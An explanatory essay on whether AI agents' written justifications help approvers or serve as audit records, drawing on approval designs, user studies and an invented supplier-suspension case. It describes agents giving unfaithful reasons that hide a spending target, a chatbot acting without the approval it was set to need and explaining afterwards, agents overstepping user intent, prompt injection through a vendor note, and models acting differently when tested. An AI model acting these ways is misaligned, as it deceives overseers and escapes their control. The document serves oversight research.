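# AI justifications for actions as audit records rather than approval aids

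## An AI agent proposes an action and says why

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines AI agents as systems that combine language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with other components to call and execute external tools. A tool may search a database, run a command on a computer, send an email or make a payment. The model picks the tool and fills in the details, ordinary software carries out the call, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step.

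Since these steps have effects outside the conversation, operators often make an agent ask before it takes one. Some also require the agent to submit a *justification* with the request, a text in which it tells someone else why the action should go ahead. The justification may help whoever has to approve or reject the action. It may also be kept as a record for people to consult if something goes wrong. Arguably, this second use makes justifications worth requiring even if they don't help with the approval decision.

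### What an approval request contains

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Before an agent writes a file, runs a command or submits a workflow, it can show the user the proposed action and wait for a yes or no. By default, the agent can read files and edit the user's own project without approval. It must ask before it submits a workflow or writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because an unapproved change to its own configuration could change its permissions.

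Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works similarly. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates the sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when it has to ask. In the usual setup, Codex asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that needs the network. OpenAI's instructions to the model, which appear in a code change titled *refactoring with_escalated_permissions to use SandboxPermissions instead*, also require it to explain in one sentence, in a field named "justification", why the command needs extra permissions.

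The *approver* is the person or system that allows or blocks an action before it happens. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends Codex's requests to a second agent, which decides and returns a rationale for its decision. This rationale is separate from the justification, which is the first agent's case for the action. OpenAI calls the second agent a "reviewer", but that word is better kept for people who examine an action afterwards, such as auditors, investigators and courts.

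Not every agent asks the user before acting. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four asked the user to make decisions at least some of the time. The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, controls a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for it. It opened Gmail without asking, although ordinary ChatGPT needed permission to do so.

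### The supplier and the three invoices

Accounts departments already use agents, with some check before money is paid out. PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* reported in August 2026 on an agent from the software company Coupa. Coupa says that the agent prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks in production, and that a person or a separate system had to approve the release of the money. Microsoft's Payables Agent takes suppliers' invoices from a company mailbox, identifies the supplier and drafts an entry for the accounts. It involves a person when it cannot find a match or when a business decision needs approval. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* lists approval flows and anomaly detection among the features still to come.

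In an invented case that goes one step further than these products, a company's accounts agent checks incoming invoices and can propose changes to a supplier's account, but needs approval to make them. It proposes to suspend a supplier and withhold payment, giving the justification "three invoices duplicate earlier ones". A manager reads the sentence, finds it plausible and approves the proposal.

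Weeks later the supplier complains that the invoices were genuine and billed for repeat deliveries of the same goods at the same price. While looking into the complaint, the company discovers that the finance director had instructed the agent to keep monthly spending under a target. The manager had not known about this instruction.

These facts do not show why the agent proposed the suspension. It may simply have mistaken repeat orders for duplicates. It may have searched for payments to hold back because of the target, then cited the matching invoices as a presentable reason. Or the invoices may have looked doubtful, but not doubtful enough for the agent to propose a suspension without the target. In that case, the sentence on file is true but omits the target's influence.

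A manager could plausibly approve an agent's proposal without knowing all of the agent's instructions. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Payables Agent receives high-level business instructions that Microsoft sets in the agent's code and does not show to users. Someone who approves that agent's work has therefore not read everything that shaped its proposals, though nothing suggests that the hidden instructions include a spending target.

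### Three records of one action

When the company goes back over the suspension, it may find up to three kinds of record.

The *action log* is the record of what the system did: its commands, tool calls, inputs, outputs and times. Codex can export a log that shows whether each tool call was approved or denied, and whether that decision came from the user or the configuration. It also records whether the tool succeeded, how long it took, and a snippet of its output. OpenAI leaves this export off by default, and even when it is on, the log includes only the length of a user's prompt unless the company using Codex chooses to store the text. If the finance director had typed the spending target into an agent with this kind of logging, the log would contain the length of the prompt but not the target.

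Logs can be incomplete in other ways too. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that records a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned. A reviewer can tell that the call took place but cannot reconstruct it. In the supplier case, a log like that would show that the agent looked up invoices but not which ones.

The *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, is the text that a model writes for itself while it works. It is not addressed to the approver, who often never sees it. OpenAI's automated approver, for example, receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact request, but not the hidden reasoning. Some model providers also withhold the trace from the company that runs the agent, so that company cannot archive it.

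The justification is shorter than either of these and has a different reader, the approver. The agent writes it before acting, to support its request.

Record-keeping rules do not always distinguish an agent's justification from its trace. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, sets out four tiers of logging. The lowest keeps almost nothing, and the next lets a company reconstruct "what happened" but not "why it happened". From the third tier upwards, the agent must also generate explicit reasoning before it calls a tool, and the company must log it. Reasoning written for the log is closer to a justification than to a trace. Yet FINOS warns that it may be incomplete where a provider hides the model's internal reasoning, as though the logged text were a shorter version of that internal reasoning. The two can also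 differ in content, as the supplier case shows. The company might find the following under two of the possible histories.

| | The agent mistook repeat orders for duplicates | The agent was searching for payments to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | "three invoices duplicate earlier ones" | "three invoices duplicate earlier ones" |
| Action log | Opens the three invoices, searches for earlier ones with the same amounts, requests the suspension | Reads the month's total spending, searches for invoices with matching amounts, requests the suspension |
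| Reasoning trace | Compares amounts and descriptions, concludes that the supplier has billed twice | Weighs the total against the target before turning to the invoices, or mentions only the invoices |

The justification is the same in both columns, so the company cannot tell from it alone which history occurred. The company can find out from the log if the agent looked up the month's spending as a separate step and the log recorded it. If the figure was already in the model's context from an earlier task, there would be no lookup to record. The trace can help if it mentions the target, but the trace, like the justification, may omit something that influenced the model.

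Michael and Roesner encountered a small mismatch of this sort when Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking them, although they had set one of its permissions to "Needs approval". The record of the tool call, visible in their browser's console, had a flag marking approval as not required. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt. This was an explanation after the event rather than a justification accompanying a request, but the difficulty is the same. The flag shows that the system didn't ask for approval, but not why. Claude's explanation offers a cause, which the researchers had no way to check without access to the closed product's internals.

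The action that a system executes can also differ from the one the user approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval design, cites work on this problem, which is called "approval laundering". A justification stored on its own would describe the approved action but not the executed one.

### Two jobs for one sentence

The manager and the later investigators read the same five words for different purposes.

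For the manager, the justification is an *approval aid*, valuable if it makes the decision more accurate. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that the action itself may not contain the information an approver needs. A request to suspend a supplier looks the same whether or not the supplier has billed twice. The justification gives the manager something to check, namely three invoices and the earlier ones they supposedly repeat. If the supplier is right, the justification failed as an approval aid in this case. Experiments can test whether approvers do check and whether they decide better when given a reason.

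For the investigators, the justification is an *audit record*. It lets people establish, after the action, what reason the agent gave and what the manager had to go on. Because it was recorded before anyone knew there would be a dispute, it is more reliable than memory, especially the manager's memory once people are assigning blame. It still serves this purpose if the manager was wrong to approve the action, and investigators will mostly want it in those cases. A justification that helps the manager greatly but that the company fails to store is not an audit record.

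People who work with agents seem to want both to judge an action and to reconstruct it later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) interviewed and surveyed software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents. The practitioners cared whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

Nian and colleagues focus on what happens after an agent acts. In their main example, an agent sends an email on someone's behalf, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. This raises three questions about what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They use *accountability* to mean the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility. A system has *auditability* if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence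 to make this possible. They argue that in most deployed agent systems, nobody could answer the three questions with confidence.

PYMNTS describes a Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, that creates a tamper-resistant record of what a person authorised an agent to do. Such a record could prove that the manager approved the suspension, but it would not show why the agent had proposed it. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a paper on software design for agents, calls for a record of every action that includes why the agent decided to take it.

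Later readers would put the supplier file to three uses:

- **Review** would ask the record to show what the agent did, what information and instructions it was working from, and whether the company's rules allowed the suspension.
- **Contestation**, a challenge by someone whom the decision affects and who has a chance of getting it changed, would ask the record for a ground specific enough for the supplier to answer.
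- **Attribution**, deciding which people or organisations answer for the action and for what part of it, would ask the record to show what the finance director, the manager and the maker of the agent each contributed.

The central question is whether a company should require the sentence for these later readers even if it never improved approvals. A sceptic could argue from Nian and colleagues' scheme that a good action log might be enough. In that scheme, a sound audit ends in a verdict with five parts, none of which is a stated reason: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what guarantees the integrity of the record.

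The main worry, more serious than redundancy, is that the stated reason may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not name the factors that actually produced the action. Tamper-proof storage prevents later changes to a reason, but it can't correct one that was misleading when the agent wrote it. If the spending target drove the suspension, the company has stored the wrong reason, and its investigators may spend their first week comparing invoices because of it.

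## Justifications as help for the person who approves

A justification is most useful to an approver when it points to something they can check faster than they could redo the agent's work. To find out whether a supplier has billed twice, the manager would have to go through the supplier's account, match invoices to deliveries and rule out repeat orders. A justification that gives the numbers of the three invoices and the three earlier ones reduces this to checking six documents. If it adds that the warehouse has a delivery note for only one invoice in each pair, the manager can look for the missing notes and have an answer in minutes.

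The sentence that the manager actually received is much less helpful. "Three invoices duplicate earlier ones" states a conclusion without giving invoice numbers. Even if the manager had tracked the invoices down, they would have shown the same goods at the same price, as repeat orders also would. Someone who values justifications as approval aids can reply that the company asked for the wrong kind of sentence and should have required the agent to cite the documents needed to make the decision.

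This view is also attractive because the manager's check works whether or not the agent acted for the reason it stated. If the supplier had billed twice, the suspension would be reasonable even if the agent had started its search because of a spending target.

The useful measure of whether justifications help approvers is the gap between how often they approve actions that should go ahead and how often they approve actions that should not. A justification that widens this gap helps approvers tell good proposals from bad ones, while one that raises both rates equally only makes the agent more persuasive. Acceptance rates alone cannot show this difference, because a manager who approves everything also approves every good proposal.

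That can still look like progress where most proposals are good. Suppose that 95 of every 100 proposals are sound, and that adding a reason raises the approval rate by ten percentage points for sound and unsound proposals alike. On average, 9.5 more sound actions and 0.5 more unsound ones then go through per 100 proposals. The approver makes fewer mistakes in total, but the company is worse off if an unsound action does more than 19 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked sound one.

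### Evidence that an approver can check

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the experiment closest to this situation. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An attacker has hidden instructions in a vendor's note that lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only the file's history reveals the problem.

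Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but combined them in a sentence above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Volunteers could open the records behind that sentence.

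People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests on the basic screen, 43.3% with the exact details, 32.5% with the log and 24.2% with the summary sentence. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% on the basic screen to 85.8% with the summary. The median decision took 16 seconds on the basic screen, 39 with the log and 33 with the summary. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The extra benefit of the summary over the log is uncertain, since the 95% credible interval runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to about 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the summary.

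Like a good justification, the summary sentence states a fact that matters to the decision and links to the evidence. But a separate monitor writes it from recorded events and never uses the agent's account of itself. None of the four screens included the agent's own case for the action. In the invoice example, an agent under an attacker's influence might well have written "the auditor needs this report", which would not have helped the approver.

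So approvers make fewer mistakes when they have evidence to check, but it is unclear whether agents' justifications would supply that evidence. A search found no experiment that shows approvers the same agent actions with and without the agent's justification, though one may exist. The closest research is on AI advice, in which a system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person decides.

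### Right advice and wrong advice

Explanations improved decisions overall in an early experiment. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed 102 people photographs of food and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. People who worked alone answered 46% of the questions correctly. Those who got recommendations from a simulated AI, which was wrong a quarter of the time, answered 68% correctly, and those who also got explanations answered 74% correctly.

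Everyone in the explanation group saw explanations in two formats. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with photographs (78% correct) and lists (81%). When it was wrong, they answered 63% correctly with photographs but only 48% with lists. Yet they said they trusted the AI more when it gave them lists. The researchers separated the results by whether the AI was right only when comparing the two formats, so it is unclear whether either format helped people notice the AI's errors better than a recommendation alone.

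In one case the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Pictures of fries beside a plate of churros make the mistake easy to see. With a list, the reader has to compare the words with the plate, and Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people followed the AI's recommendation to save themselves that effort. The manager's five-word justification resembles the list. A screen that showed the matching invoices side by side would be closer to the pictures.

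In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants answered once on their own, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while others were shown which facts about the student had counted most, through coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a written text. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. When it contradicted a participant's first answer, the participant switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

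Written explanations were the most persuasive. They multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, though this estimate is very imprecise. An odds ratio of 6.5 doesn't mean that people switched 6.5 times as often. The data on texts and charts also came from a later round that used a different AI for the suggestions, which could account for part of the difference.

Among participants with no experience of AI, the texts were almost as persuasive when the AI was wrong as when it was right. More experienced participants were harder to persuade in both cases. Spillner and colleagues did not test this breakdown statistically. The table shows it alongside the results from the other two experiments.

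| Experiment and what people saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues: photographs of similar meals | 78% | 37% | 41 |
| Buçinca and colleagues: list of ingredients | 81% | 52% | 29 |
| Spillner and colleagues: text, people with AI experience | 51.1% | 36.9% | 14 |
| Spillner and colleagues: text, people without AI experience | 76.7% | 73.3% | 3 |
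| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*: basic prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 37 |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*: summary linked to records | 85.8% | 24.2% | 62 |

The gaps can be compared only within an experiment. For instance, the dropout figures cover only cases in which the AI had contradicted the participant, while the other figures cover every decision. Each question in the meals experiment had two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had given the AI's answer.

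Many participants in the dropout experiment barely read the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one of them as an attention test, and 87% of the people who reached it missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which probably made the explanation seem not worth reading. Across the experiment, people took about half as long over their final answer when the AI agreed with them. A manager who already finds a proposal plausible may skim the justification in the same way, even when the proposal is wrong.

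Professionals doing familiar work may respond differently from online volunteers. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a scheduling assistant on 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers or their assistants. The assistant proposed six changes to a shift plan, with or without short reasons such as "reduction of overstaffing". On average, staff accepted 4.44 of the six changes without reasons and 4.50 with them. Their confidence hardly changed either. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and these totals do not show whether the reasons helped staff accept good changes and reject bad ones.

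The participants also wore eye-tracking glasses. When the screen showed reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. But planners would need to look at the schedule to notice that a change was a bad idea, and the eye-tracking data can't show whether they needed to check it less or checked it too little.

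### Reasons with nothing in them

An empty reason can raise acceptance because people may notice that a reason is given without considering its content. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues found that people would accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Langer's group proposed that people examine an excuse carefully only when something prompts them to, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) recount in *Beyond Satisfaction*. Many approval requests are for something small. "This command is necessary to complete the task" would fit almost any of them, and an approver in a hurry may accept it as an explanation.

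Later experiments with AI systems have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI's classifications, and another in which they increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when people thought a machine had. In their own experiment, 189 people practised choosing the best age to claim US retirement benefits. Those given useful explanations made smaller errors in a later test than those given empty ones, but both groups found their explanations equally satisfying. This was a learning task, but the result suggests that a company cannot find out whether justifications help its managers by asking if they like them.

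An AI's recommendation can sway people considerably even without a justification. In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023), a simulated AI fact-checker told 300 people whether health claims were true, and was set to be wrong half the time. When it gave a verdict without a reason, more than half of people still moved their opinion towards it.

An explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive. In part of an experiment with 1,192 participants, described in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). A false verdict from an AI raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the false verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation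 lowered it by another 0.72. The researchers had filtered the language model's explanations for relevance and repetition, so unfiltered ones might mislead people less. People were also less inclined to believe a false headline when the explanation didn't logically support the verdict, so at least some of them were following the argument.

### The fiftieth prompt

Participants in these experiments judged at most a couple of dozen items, whereas someone using a coding agent may answer hundreds of requests in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval.

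Most commands are probably harmless, so approving 97% of them need not be careless. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer another method, not because they spotted a danger. Still, the contrast suggests that the same people exercise more judgement over a plan than over its individual steps. If so, a justification is more likely to help when it accompanies a plan.

Anthropic also tested how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated approver blocked 89% of the same commands.

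Anthropic was assessing its own product, and published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval as the default. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users, although they knew someone was evaluating them. More importantly, the experiment did not compare prompts with and without justifications, so it can't show that justifications fail. It does suggest that by the fiftieth prompt very few people would read closely enough to benefit from one, even if they might later take the blame for clicking yes.

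A better justification would not help users who no longer see the approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have either used a mode that bypasses permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

### Keeping the agent's case from the approver

If a persuasive reason can make a bad action look acceptable, one remedy is to hide the reason from the approver. Anthropic does this with its automated approver, a separate language model that examines riskier actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes tool outputs and everything the agent wrote about its actions.

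The company did not want the agent to be able to talk the approver into a bad decision. An agent might claim, for example, that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, which takes no effort to write and may be hard for the approver to disprove. The company removed the tool outputs because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

When Anthropic put the agent's messages and the tool outputs back into the transcript, the approver did worse on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic thinks that a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. The company added both kinds of text at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of the agent's justifications.

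The approver needs some account of what the action is for. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the approver let the fewest dangerous actions through but also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. In the deployed design, that account comes from the user's messages.

Withholding the agent's text has a drawback. If the agent asks to cancel a computing job by a number that the user never mentioned, the approver can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A justification that cited the right line in the job list would let the approver check, if they could open the list. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to attacks.

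Withholding the agent's justifications does not prevent every mistaken approval either. The deployed approver still let through 17% of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the approver had recognised the danger but, even without seeing the agent's justification, had read too much into something the user had said. For instance, a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

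OpenAI's automated approver does receive the agent's visible updates and tool outputs. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, planted instructions never succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with its approver running, but succeeded 5.83% of the time against an OpenAI model with OpenAI's approver. Anthropic also reports that its latest models fell for only 0.09% of the attacks with no approver at all, so the difference is weak evidence about what an approver should read.

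A human approver who doesn't see the agent's reasons needs other information instead. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, people did worst when they saw only the short description. A company could show its managers the relevant records and still require the agent to write a justification, which would be filed without the managers seeing it. The justification then couldn't sway the approval, though it might still persuade a later reviewer.

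### Which approvals a justification can improve

No study appears to have directly compared approvals of agents' actions with and without justifications, so it has not been established that justifications fail to improve them. Research on AI advice supports a narrower claim, that adding a reason does not reliably help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, and that a convincing reason for a bad recommendation can mislead them further. The risk is probably greatest when requests come quickly, the reason is fluent prose and the approver has no easy way to check it. Explanations of advice do sometimes help, as in the meals experiment, where people made better decisions with explanations than without.

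The claim is probably false for some approvals. A justification should help when the decision depends on a fact missing from the request, the justification states that fact, and the approver can look it up in the time available. Suspending a supplier meets these conditions if the agent cites the invoices and delivery notes, but approving the fiftieth shell command of the afternoon usually doesn't.

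A justification may also help when it makes a claim about what the approver wants, since the approver can check that from memory. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a software project) and tried to delete the copies on a remote server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If the agent had written "you asked me to delete the old branches from the server", the user could have corrected it at once.

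## Justifications as a record for later review

A company could find that its managers approve no better with justifications than without them, and still have a reason to make its agent write them. The argument for keeping them as records has four premises:

1. A reviewer can judge things that the approver could not.
2. A justification tells the reviewer something that the action log does not.
3. The company can store a justification without letting it sway the approver.
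4. Expecting a review leads to better actions in the first place.

The argument fails without the first two. The others affect how much the records cost and how much good they do.

### What a reviewer has that the approver lacks

The manager who approved the suspension had one request to read, a few minutes to decide, and no way of knowing the outcome. A later reviewer can spend a day on the file, call the warehouse, and read the supplier's complaint. The company can also choose a reviewer who had no part in the decision.

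Reviewers can also compare cases. Suppose the agent proposed 40 suspensions in a year, all for duplicate invoices, and 30 of them fell in the last week of a month. If the proposals were spread evenly, only about nine would fall in that week. A manager who saw these requests one at a time would probably miss the pattern.

Some evidence suggests that records help people who did not see the work being done. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models the records of coding agents' work and asked what fault each agent had been trying to fix. The models named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with at most 17% for any model when they saw only the final code. The records contained the agents' own remarks as well as their tool calls, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of stated reasons.

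Knowing the outcome can mislead a reviewer as well as help. Once the reviewer knows the invoices were genuine, the manager's approval may look careless, even if the same evidence would have convinced most people at the time. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was. A justification partly protects against this because it preserves what the agent claimed before anyone knew the result. The company can reduce the bias further by showing the reviewer the request and evidence first, and revealing the outcome only after the reviewer has written down whether they would have approved. The review should also include suspensions that nobody complained about, because without them the reviewer cannot tell whether vague justifications are a sign of bad suspensions or whether the agent always writes vaguely.

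Review comes too late for some harms, such as the bankruptcy of a supplier still waiting for payment or the deletion of a database with no backup. For irreversible actions, a record can't replace a technical block or a careful approval. It can help prevent the next mistake, but only if someone changes the agent's permissions or instructions as a result.

A more mundane objection is that nobody will read the records. At five minutes each, 500 requests a week would take about 42 hours to review, while a random sample of 25 would take about two hours. If 2% of requests are bad, one sample has a 40% chance of including at least one bad request, and four weekly samples together have an 87% chance. The reviewer still has to recognise the bad request.

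Most of the remaining records would stay unread until someone complained. That may be enough for suspensions, since suppliers notice when they aren't paid. It wouldn't work for an agent that draws up lists of companies to invite to bid, because a supplier left off the list may never find out.

### The same suspension for two reasons

A justification could help a reviewer distinguish between agents whose action logs are identical. Suppose agents at two companies each opened a supplier's account, read three invoices, found earlier ones with the same amounts and asked to suspend the supplier. One agent mistook repeat orders for duplicates. The other was misdirected by a spending target in its instructions, which led it to look for payments it could hold back.

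The companies need different remedies. The one with the mistaken agent could make it check delivery notes before calling an invoice a duplicate. This would do little about the misdirected agent, which might find another reason to withhold payment next month. Its company needs to withdraw the target or tell the agent not to withhold payment in order to meet it.

Honest justifications would distinguish the two cases, because the misdirected agent would add that spending is over target. If it omits the target, the justifications match, as the logs do, and its company may waste time improving invoice matching. A justification is evidence of what caused an action only to the extent that it is faithful.

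A justification records the reason the agent gave for asking permission, which a list of tool calls may not contain. For example, an agent could read three invoices and ask to suspend the supplier, either for billing twice or for charging more than the agreed price. The log of tool calls might be the same in both cases, but the reviewer would have to check different documents.

### Logging actions and leaving reasons out

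Some designers of audit systems would record the actions in detail and leave out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a recorder that stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the results of any policy checks
- who approved the action, and the prompt they saw
- the command that actually ran
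- what changed as a result
- the sources and earlier outputs that the agent used
- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that delegated the task

They call the first of these "intent", but it holds only the tool's name and the details of the call. They exclude chains of thought because these vary between models and versions and raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and because contracts may forbid logging them.

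These objections apply mainly to reasoning traces. A company can set the format of a justification, and the model produces it as ordinary output. A justification may contain private information, but so may the tool calls the recorder stores. The recorder would also capture some justifications, because it keeps the prompt shown to the approver.

A better argument for leaving reasons out is that a complete enough log makes them unnecessary. If the company kept all the agent's instructions and inputs, a reviewer would find the spending target whether or not the agent mentioned it. An investigator could then rerun the agent with and without the target. If it proposed the suspension nine times out of ten with the target and once out of ten without it, that would be much better evidence of the target's influence than the agent's own account.

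Many companies would struggle to run this test months later. The provider may have withdrawn the model, the supplier's account will have changed, and the log may contain only a fingerprint of a document rather than its text. Without the test, a reviewer may have hundreds of pages of input and no indication of which ones mattered. As Nian and colleagues note, a trace shows what each step did but not what it relied on. A justification that cites three invoices at least gives the reviewer somewhere to start, although the action may have depended on other inputs.

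A company that could keep only one of the two should therefore keep the actions and inputs, but it can usually keep both. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system used 512 bytes of storage and about 48 microseconds per event on synthetic workloads. A two-sentence justification would add a few hundred bytes and the time the model needs to write it.

### Filing the reason without showing it

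Filing a justification without showing it to the approver keeps it from swaying the decision, but the record then shows only what the agent wrote, not what the approver was told. A reviewer who doesn't know this might blame the approver for missing an obvious flaw. The record therefore has to state who saw the justification and when.

The company also loses a chance to catch mistakes. A manager who knows that this supplier delivers the same order every fortnight could immediately reject the justification "three invoices duplicate earlier ones". One compromise is to show the justification after the manager has decided but before the action runs, and let the manager change the decision. The company could then record both decisions and learn whether justifications improve its approvals.

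A hidden justification can still persuade the reviewer. Dai and colleagues asked their three models to quote the evidence for their answers, then used a mechanical rule to trace who had written each passage. Only 69%, 41% and 48% of the quotations came from something other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. The models' own estimates of these shares were 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher. They often relied on the agent's account while reporting independent support for it.

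The researchers did not measure whether people make the same mistake. Still, it seems sensible for reviewers to read the log and the inputs before the agent's justification.

### Doctors and police officers who had to give reasons

The best evidence that expecting a review improves conduct comes from studies of people. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, ran a randomised trial with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial covered respiratory infections for which guidelines advise against antibiotics. In some practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections was asked to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left it blank, the record showed that no justification had been given. Nobody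 had to approve the prescription, so any benefit came from writing the justification and expecting that others might read it.

Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the justification prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. The researchers attributed a reduction of 7.0 percentage points to the prompt (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1), or about seven fewer unnecessary prescriptions per hundred such visits.

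The effect did not last once the prompts stopped, so having to write reasons seems to have restrained the doctors without giving them a lasting habit. Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017) reports a follow-up a year later, whose starting figures differ slightly from the trial's. Inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% among clinicians who no longer had to justify their prescriptions, while in the control practices it had fallen from 14.2% to 11.8%. The two groups no longer differed reliably. Clinicians who had instead been compared with their peers still prescribed fewer unnecessary antibiotics than the controls.

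The New York police provide a less controlled example. In 2013 a commander ordered patrol officers to write a narrative explaining why they had stopped each suspect, and to give their supervisors a copy after every shift. *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo, 2018) used interrupted time series analysis to compare trends before and after the order in more than three million records of stops. The share of stops that produced evidence of the suspected crime rose immediately.

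The share of stops that turn up evidence can rise even when officers find less of it. If they went from 100 stops with 10 finds to 50 stops with 8, the success rate would rise from 10% to 16%. That would still be an improvement for people who would otherwise be stopped without good cause.

The order came a day after a filing in a legal challenge to the police's tactics. Mummolo argues that officers could hardly have anticipated the order, which makes its effect easier to measure. But there was no comparison group, and officers may have been reacting partly to the lawsuit. According to his dissertation, officers he interviewed said they took the order as a sign of closer scrutiny and became more cautious.

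Neither study separates the effect of expecting to be read from the effect of having to write. A doctor may have decided against prescribing an antibiotic because the prompt made her think again, because she didn't want colleagues to see a weak justification, or because she didn't feel like typing. The officers' interviews suggest that scrutiny explains the change in New York, but the antibiotic trial is stronger evidence that requiring people to give reasons can change their behaviour at all.

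### What could stand in for expectation

The doctors and the officers had reputations to protect. In a simple model, someone gains *g* from a shortcut and loses *L* if a reviewer discovers it. If the chance of discovery is *p*, that person has reason to be careful when *pL > g*. If reviewers check 5% of cases and recognise every shortcut they see, the loss has to be more than 20 times the gain.

An AI agent has no salary or reputation to lose in this way, and often won't remember a review when it starts its next task. Training could have a similar effect, though. If a developer used reviewers' findings to reward sound proposals and penalise bad ones, later versions of the model would make sound proposals more often, whether or not they expected anyone to check. But if reviewers end up grading the writing, training would reward justifications that satisfy reviewers rather than good actions.

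An operator could also tell the agent that an auditor will read its justification. This might make the agent more careful, since a model can respond to that statement as it does to other instructions. Some models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which makes an effect plausible but also suggests that the agent could become less careful whenever it inferred that nobody would look.

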